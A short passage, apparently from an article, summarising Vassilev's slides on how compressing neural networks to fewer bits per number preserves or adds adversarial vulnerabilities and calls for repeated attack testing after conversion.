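Vassilev also warns about shrinking networks to fit small computers. A network stored with fewer bits per number keeps the original's vulnerabilities to adversarial attack and can gain new ones. Engineers would therefore have to repeat the attack tests on the converted network, as the W-shaped process requires them to do for accuracy. His slides mostly set out research plans, so they are better evidence of which problems the two industries share than of how to solve them.
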